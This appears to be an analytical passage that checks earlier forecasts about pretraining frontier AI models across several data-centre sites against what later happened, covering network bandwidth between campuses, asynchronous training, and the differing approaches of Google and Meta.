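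Patel and colleagues correctly predicted that companies would build the networks, and expected them to carry about 5 Pbps between campuses in one region and 1 Pbps between regions. Meta has since described links of 16–48 Pbps for Prometheus, while Microsoft's network between regions supports up to 0.4 Pbps.

Developers have not needed the networks for pretraining as soon as predicted. Single campuses have grown faster than the largest known runs, despite the limits expected from construction times, permits, regulations and power.

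Patel and colleagues also predicted a return to asynchronous training, in which copies of the model don't all update together. They said every frontier model up to then had been trained synchronously. Asynchronous methods have since become common in reinforcement learning. For pretraining, Google has published an asynchronous method but hasn't said that it used the method for a frontier model, and Meta still prefers to synchronise fully.

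Russinovich's forecast was more cautious. In Semafor's *Microsoft Azure CTO*, he said, "I don't think we're too far away", but he wasn't sure when companies would need to train across sites and thought it could be years, so his timing is hard to fault. He also thought the data centres would probably have to be near each other, which looks too pessimistic now that Microsoft has connected sites about 1,100 km apart. A year later, Microsoft quoted him as saying that nobody had yet run into the problem.

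Epoch AI's forecast has held up best so far, partly because it covers a later period. Epoch AI expects runs above 10 GW to use networks of sites that each range from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts. It makes no clear prediction for runs between 1 and 10 GW, where developers will first have to decide whether to split a run. Epoch AI also points out that the owner of a network can keep expanding it after the original sites are full by connecting another site.

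Google's team and Meta's engineers agree that pretraining will spread across sites, but disagree about how. Google's team expects bandwidth and hardware reliability to become severe constraints, and would accept copies of the model that temporarily differ. It also argues that its method compares better with data parallelism as training gets larger, so the largest runs, which need it most, would lose the least quality. Meta's engineers want distant sites to produce the same result as a single cluster, and pursue this through better scheduling and networks. Google's view is more convincing for clusters of several million chips or sites with slow links. Below that size, a company that can afford dedicated fibre has little reason to risk a worse model.

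Developers already normally spread their total work over several regions, and Google and Meta pretrain across neighbouring buildings. Pretraining across distant regions will probably remain uncommon until at least 2028, because individual campuses planned for that year can supply the power EPRI expects the largest run to need. A company whose largest campus is much smaller than its rivals' has reason to start earlier. Microsoft is in that position until it finishes the Wisconsin expansion, and it already has a network link between distant regions.
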